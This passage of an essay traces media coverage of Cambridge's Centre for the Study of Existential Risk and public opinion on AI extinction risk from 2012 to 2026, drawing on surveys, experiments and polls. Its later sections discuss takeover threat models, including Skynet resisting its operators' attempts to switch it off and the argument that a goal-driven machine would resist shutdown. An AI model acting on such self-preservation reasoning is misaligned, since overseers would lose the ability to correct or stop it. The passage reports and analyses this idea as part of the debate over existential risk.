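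One of them was Shahar Avin, a software engineer and philosopher of science at CSER, who said of AI's dangers, "It won't be about The Terminator!" He thought a likelier culprit was an algorithm for selling online advertisements that learns it can sell more of them if its readers are robots instead of people. The example makes the same point as Price's furniture factory, in terms more familiar to magazine readers. Avin's remark was a more direct correction than any in the 2012 stories, and Benson printed it in his second paragraph. Alongside it, he quoted Julius Weitzdörfer, who studied the legal aftermath of the Fukushima nuclear disaster, on Donald Trump's presidency.

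The American journal Science followed in January 2018 with a profile headed "Taming the monsters of tomorrow", which is listed in SurfDoc's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry. Headline writers still drew on action films, but The Independent's Bruce Willis, the Guardian's A-Team and WIRED's X-Men cast CSER's people as the heroes. That was kinder than "Terminator studies" and probably more useful for recruiting, but it still presented the work as an adventure, when most of it consisted of workshops and papers.

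### The report on malicious uses of AI

In February 2018, 26 researchers from CSER, FHI, the AI developer OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI within about five years. Hundreds of news outlets, including Reuters and the New York Times, covered it. Its focus on misuse by people gave CSER a good chance to move press coverage away from the Terminator films.

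Some reporters wrote about the risks without mentioning a film. A 2018 story in Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, described automated hacking, sabotaged driverless cars and faked recordings of public officials. It noted that realistic fake videos had begun to appear online while the authors were still writing about them. The story mentioned Cambridge but not CSER.

The coverage on the BBC's website was more mixed. In *AI ripe for exploitation, experts warn*, Avin explained that the report dealt with technology that already existed or was likely to exist within five years. The article was illustrated with a picture of a robot pointing, and the writer introduced Avin's examples as ways that AI could turn "rogue". In all of them, though, a person misuses the software, for instance by training a drone to recognise and attack someone.

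The news agency AFP quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, saying that the report was about how "people could do deliberate harm with AI". AFP's story, which BusinessWorld ran as *Security experts raise the alarm over 'malicious use' of AI tech*, also retold a scene from the report in which a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb recognises and kills the German finance minister. AFP called it a "sci-fi storyline", a fair description of a scene invented as an illustration. As in 2012, the researchers had supplied some of the material for the coverage they wanted to avoid.

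In the University of Cambridge announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that we live in a world that "could become fraught" with everyday hazards from the misuse of AI. AFP dropped this qualifier too and described the world as already fraught with them. It also listed Hawking among more than 100 "robotics and AI entrepreneurs" who had petitioned the United Nations about killer robots the year before. Hawking wasn't an entrepreneur, and AFP had probably confused that petition with a similar open letter he signed in 2015. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, also introduced the report by mentioning Hawking and Musk, though neither had written it.

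SiliconANGLE had assessed the "Terminator" threat in 2012, but in the headline of *It's true, says new report* (2018) it warned that AI would "go 'Black Mirror'", after the British television series about technology and its misuse. That comparison suits the report far better than *The Terminator* does. In New Zealand, though, Newshub listed drones, fake videos and automated hacking in its *Social Snapshot* (2018) and then asked how to avoid "the Skynet era", a reference to the AI in the Terminator films.

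### The coverage by 2019

The change of tone was clearest at The Register. In 2012 the site told readers that they were more likely to die from robots than cancer. The Register (2018) invited them to a London lecture by CSER's Adrian Currie on how to build a science of existential risk, and told them that "a sneaking fear" of machines was no substitute for measuring the danger. Currie planned to argue that the way science rewards researchers discourages the speculative work these questions need.

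The range of subjects had also widened, largely because CSER now had staff and publications. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2018) mentions worldwide coverage of its work on the environment and bioengineering as well as AI. Later that year, according to CSER, its researcher Simon Beard discussed climate change on Newsnight, the BBC's current affairs programme. Rees's new book still led to a large share of the interviews, but reporters and producers no longer relied only on the founders.

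CSER's researchers were also writing more of the coverage themselves, one of the options that Ó hÉigeartaigh had weighed in 2014. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) says that articles by Beard, Luke Kemp and Lauren Holt on the BBC's website, about the collapse of civilisations and the biggest threats to humanity, had more than 1.5 million views. The centre had about 6,300 followers on Twitter at the time, so it still needed a large news organisation to reach the public. Views don't reveal what readers made of the articles, but nobody had cut the qualifiers without asking. (The same report mentions that a CSER art exhibition closed with a screening of short films called "Rise of the Machines", which is also the subtitle of the third Terminator film.)

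By 2019, some stories mentioned the Terminator only briefly. In September 2019, *The world's governments need to begin preparing for existential risk scenarios* (Ahlstrom, 2019) covered a CSER report that offered governments 59 ways to understand and prepare for extreme risks. Ahlstrom mentioned the films once, to illustrate an AI-controlled weapons system going rogue. The rest of the article concerned pandemics, modified smallpox, melting ice sheets and nuclear winter. The Irish Times ran it under the headline *The end of the world could be upon us*, with a photograph of Greenland.

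An earlier article in the same newspaper shows why the Terminator comparison still mattered. The Irish Times' *The AI apocalypse*, from about 2017, carried a still from *Terminator Salvation*, Hawking's line about the end of the human race and an interview with Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who considered such fears a bad joke. Floridi asked whether anyone would put money into preventing "Terminator dominating earth" ahead of unemployment, terrorism or global warming. He argued that machines have no intelligence and are no cleverer than a toaster. That is a reasonable answer to the films and to talk of machines with minds of their own, but it doesn't answer Price, because the furniture factory in his example could do a great deal of damage without being intelligent in Floridi's sense.

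## 2020 to 2026: AI risk becomes ordinary news, and what the public made of it

By mid-2023, British newspapers were printing warnings of human extinction as ordinary technology news. That June, Nerlich searched a newspaper database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found about 200 in the British press, the earliest from 2007 (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). She credits the founding of CSER with putting the term on "the media map" in 2012, and says that the centre and Rees dominated the discussion for some time afterwards.

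This is the best evidence that the launch coverage had a lasting effect on newspapers. But the method favours CSER, because the phrase Nerlich searched for is part of its name. Her search would include any story that named the centre and mentioned AI, but miss a story about killer robots that never used the phrase. Her post also shows how long tabloid copy can last, since eleven years after the launch she still gave the "four greatest threats" as the centre's own focus.

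Other people gradually took over the subject. Elon Musk's name appeared more often from 2015, alongside those of Rees and Bostrom. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, quit Google and warned of the danger. At the end of that month the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The people building the technology were now raising a subject that Price had to defend as respectable in 2012. Rees, one of CSER's founders, was among the calmer voices. Nerlich notes that, a few days after the statement, The Independent reported Rees's view that AI was a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not bring "the death of humanity".

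The volume of coverage had also changed. In her London School of Economics master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) collected 196 relevant British articles from just the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She used a longer list of search terms than Nerlich, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. Most of her articles mentioned extinction only in passing. In the five she studied closely, the writers tended to quote somebody influential on the danger and then move on to jobs, regulation or misinformation.

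### From "silly" to "a distraction"

One of those five articles, a Guardian opinion piece by the novelist Stephen Marche, called talk of extinction both "silly" and "a distraction". The first complaint was familiar from 2012. The second was newer in the press, though experts had already made it in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study. It is also harder to answer, because Hinton's concern may persuade people who call the idea silly, but those who call it a distraction will think he has made matters worse.

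Nature, a leading scientific journal, took up the second complaint in a June 2023 editorial. The editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. They called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

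Price and Matthew Connelly, a historian who was then CSER's director, replied in July with *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their main argument concerned the burden of proof. In any hazardous activity, they wrote, the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments apply this rule when they run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home the few who are seriously ill.

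Price and Connelly's longest example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggested the risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which they put at about 1 in 10 million. Ó hÉigeartaigh had arrived at the same figure in 2014, also from a comparison with air travel.

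They claimed only that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to rule out an AI catastrophe, and took no side on whether one would happen. Nature published a letter from them in October. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) turned the argument into a slogan he hoped might become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

The principle is sound, but it has no obvious lower limit. If we multiply deaths by probability, a 1 in 100,000 risk to seven astronauts is as bad as a risk of roughly 1 in 100 trillion to eight billion people. Nobody can show that any given doomsday story is less likely than that, so by multiplication alone people would have to attend to all of them, including the demons that Sandberg thought nobody should fund research on. Price avoids this by adding that people should listen to experts. Leading AI scientists were worried about AI, and there is no comparable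 body of opinion about demons. But Price admits that there are major figures on both sides. His low bar gives an editor a reason not to dismiss the risk, but no way to decide how much coverage it deserves.

The critics' best reply is that a false alarm does harm too. Horváthová, who openly shares their view, lists people who already suffer from AI, such as victims of algorithmic discrimination and workers under automated surveillance. Her close reading also supports Nature's suspicion that the press was too deferential to the companies. The Independent reported the May 2023 statement under the headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", and she found that it never questioned the motives of the executives who had signed.

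The causal part of the critics' case is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets it out in steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn take attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT would explain both the investment and the talk of extinction more simply. The paper does acknowledge that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms. This criticism of companies applies much less to a university centre with no AI to sell.

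Criticism continued in 2026. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *AI's existential crisis* that when AI companies warn of the existential risks of their own technology, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) wanted readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously without letting it become an excuse to entrench American AI companies. Krasodomski's position seems better than Nature's because it leaves open how large the danger is and still takes into account who benefits from the warning.

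### CSER in the news since 2020

CSER seems to have become less newsworthy as its subject became more so. In July 2020, Alvy's Spanish blog post *El Centro para el Estudio de los Riesgos Existenciales* (2020) still introduced it as a "curious department" at Cambridge that analyses versions of the end of the world. News stories about the centre from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, though there may well be some.

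Stories about the Centre's subject are easy to find. In September 2026 mathematicians expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported the British AI minister's response to warnings of an extinction-level event in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. When the University of Cambridge used almost the same phrase in its 2012 press release, reporters responded with jokes.

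The style of argument had also spread. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he wasn't sure how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is Price's principle with numbers added. CSER may have helped to make such reasoning respectable, but reporters can now get a quotation about AI risk from a minister, a mathematician or the company that built the model.

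### Does the Terminator make people dismiss the risk?

Sandberg's silliness heuristic implies that Terminator framing leads people to dismiss AI risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, similarly lists an association with science fiction among the things that could stop society from taking the problem seriously enough. Neither Sandberg nor the agenda offers data.

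The most useful British survey is from around 2018. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, questioned an online panel of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Cave and Dihal worked at the Leverhulme Centre, the second Cambridge institute that Price had headed. They showed everyone who had heard of AI eight statements about what it might do, one of which was that it might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". The results for that statement were:

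| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Had heard the idea in the media or in conversation | 44% |
| Concerned by it | 45% |
| Excited by it | 7% |
| Thought it likely to come true | 30% |
| Thought it unlikely | 16% |

People who found the idea ridiculous would not have answered like this. But the statement doesn't mention extinction, and the survey can't show what respondents would have said if they had never seen a Terminator picture.

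The researchers also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator* and six named Steven Spielberg's *AI: Artificial Intelligence*. Better-off respondents were more likely than poorer ones to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people (47% against 39%). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because tabloids so often put a Terminator beside even harmless AI stories. If those pictures were the main source of the idea, and tabloid readers are on average poorer, one might have expected more of the poorer respondents to have heard it.

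Experiments can separate cause from effect better than surveys can. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

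So news about extinction doesn't generally make people scoff. But the researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times, which is very different from The Sun's. Nobody seems to have tested Terminator framing directly by showing two groups the same article, one with a film still and one without.

People who believe in a risk also don't necessarily act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children worked best. The paper's explanations include people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth. Neither involves robot imagery, so CSER might have struggled to mobilise the public even with ideal press coverage.

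### Does it make people worry about the wrong things?

The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, fear the opposite effect. They accept that a hostile superintelligence (a machine far beyond human abilities) is possible, but think Skynet makes people worry about it too much. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which gets far more public sympathy than the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered. In their view, a "charismatic" threat like Skynet similarly gets more attention than a dull one like climate change.

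Agar and Vilaça's argument depends on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If that is right, worrying more about Skynet means worrying less about something else. They consider new evidence about a threat a good reason to worry more, and an exciting film a bad one because it provides no evidence. They suspect that ChatGPT justified some of the recent increase in worry about AI and that films account for part of the rest.

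They don't show that people worry too much, however, because they deliberately do not estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves. If people worry too little, a film that alarms them could be correcting their view. They accept that films can do this for climate change, and think *The Day After Tomorrow* did some good despite its bad science.

The idea of a finite pool of worry is also doubtful, at least for AI. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction headlines reduced concern about AI's present harms. In their second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result just missed statistical significance after correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce it. In all groups, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction. *Worries about AI are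 usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, arguing that one worry about AI normally adds to another. The post also points out that Hoes had publicly called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", so she was unlikely to have biased the study in favour of that scenario.

None of this tests Agar and Vilaça's own example, climate change. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about the importance of other issues, but their article doesn't report the answers. The experiments also measured what individuals thought soon after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that this leaves open whether governments and funders neglect one problem while they attend to another. Gowers, at least, did take up AI after climate change had been his "anxiety of choice". He did so because many intelligent people disagreed with him and he had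 thought much less about AI, not because of a film.

### The case for the Terminator

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum called skluug thinks researchers should stop apologising for the comparison with *The Terminator*. Skluug reduces the case for concern to two claims, both true of Skynet, the film's AI. People may one day build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. If a researcher insists that the risk is nothing like the film and then describes machines killing everyone, the audience will suspect that they have misunderstood or that the researcher is hiding something.

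Skluug's most interesting point is that the scripts don't support researchers' frequent objection that the film's machines hate people. In the first film Skynet decides that all humans are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to switch it off. Many researchers fear something close to this, because a machine with almost any goal will have a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off. The BBC therefore described the plot correctly in 2012 when it said that Skynet "fought back".

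This weakens the usual complaint about malice, but Skynet still kills people on purpose, whereas Price's furniture factory would kill them as a side effect. A reader who knows only the film will be less prepared for the second kind of danger.

Skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that the war between humans and machines is too evenly matched. They also quote Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher of existential risk, who believes that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, the Bruce Willis film The Independent joked about in 2013, helped win support for work on asteroids. But astronomers had also just watched a comet hit Jupiter, and Ord doubted that the success would carry over to other risks. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who start with *The Terminator* go on to understand AI risk any better.

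### The polls of 2026 and the missing baseline

By 2026 few Americans dismissed the danger. In September, Quinnipiac University asked people how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026) concludes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is reasonable, though "could potentially" sets a low standard and people can be somewhat concerned about many things.

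Roser also compared five random-sample surveys on AI in general and found more negative than positive views in every one. In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Recent British polls mostly cover the economy or particular uses of AI, so they give less evidence of what people think about extinction. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 39% of adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a King's College London survey in which one in five people expected civil unrest and two-thirds wanted close regulation even if it slowed development.

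The polling starts too late to show whether CSER or the tabloids caused some of this concern. Our World in Data (2026) names two YouGov surveys as among the few that track such opinions over time, and its chart of one of them begins in January 2021. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) describes a survey of more than 4,000 British adults in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released and ten years after the "Terminator studies" headlines.

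The trend since 2021 also points to other causes. Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited:

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

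Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023. In that period ChatGPT was released, and warnings came from Hinton and the heads of the AI companies, who had far larger audiences than CSER ever had. The table can't show the effect of their warnings separately from that of ChatGPT.

People can now also judge AI from their own experience, and using a chatbot at work every day is a better basis for an opinion than a headline from 2012. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future. This doesn't prove that using AI causes the fear, since rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

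No study appears to have isolated the effect of CSER's press coverage on public opinion. A good study would have required surveying people in the autumn of 2012, before and after the launch, and comparing those who had seen the stories with those who hadn't.
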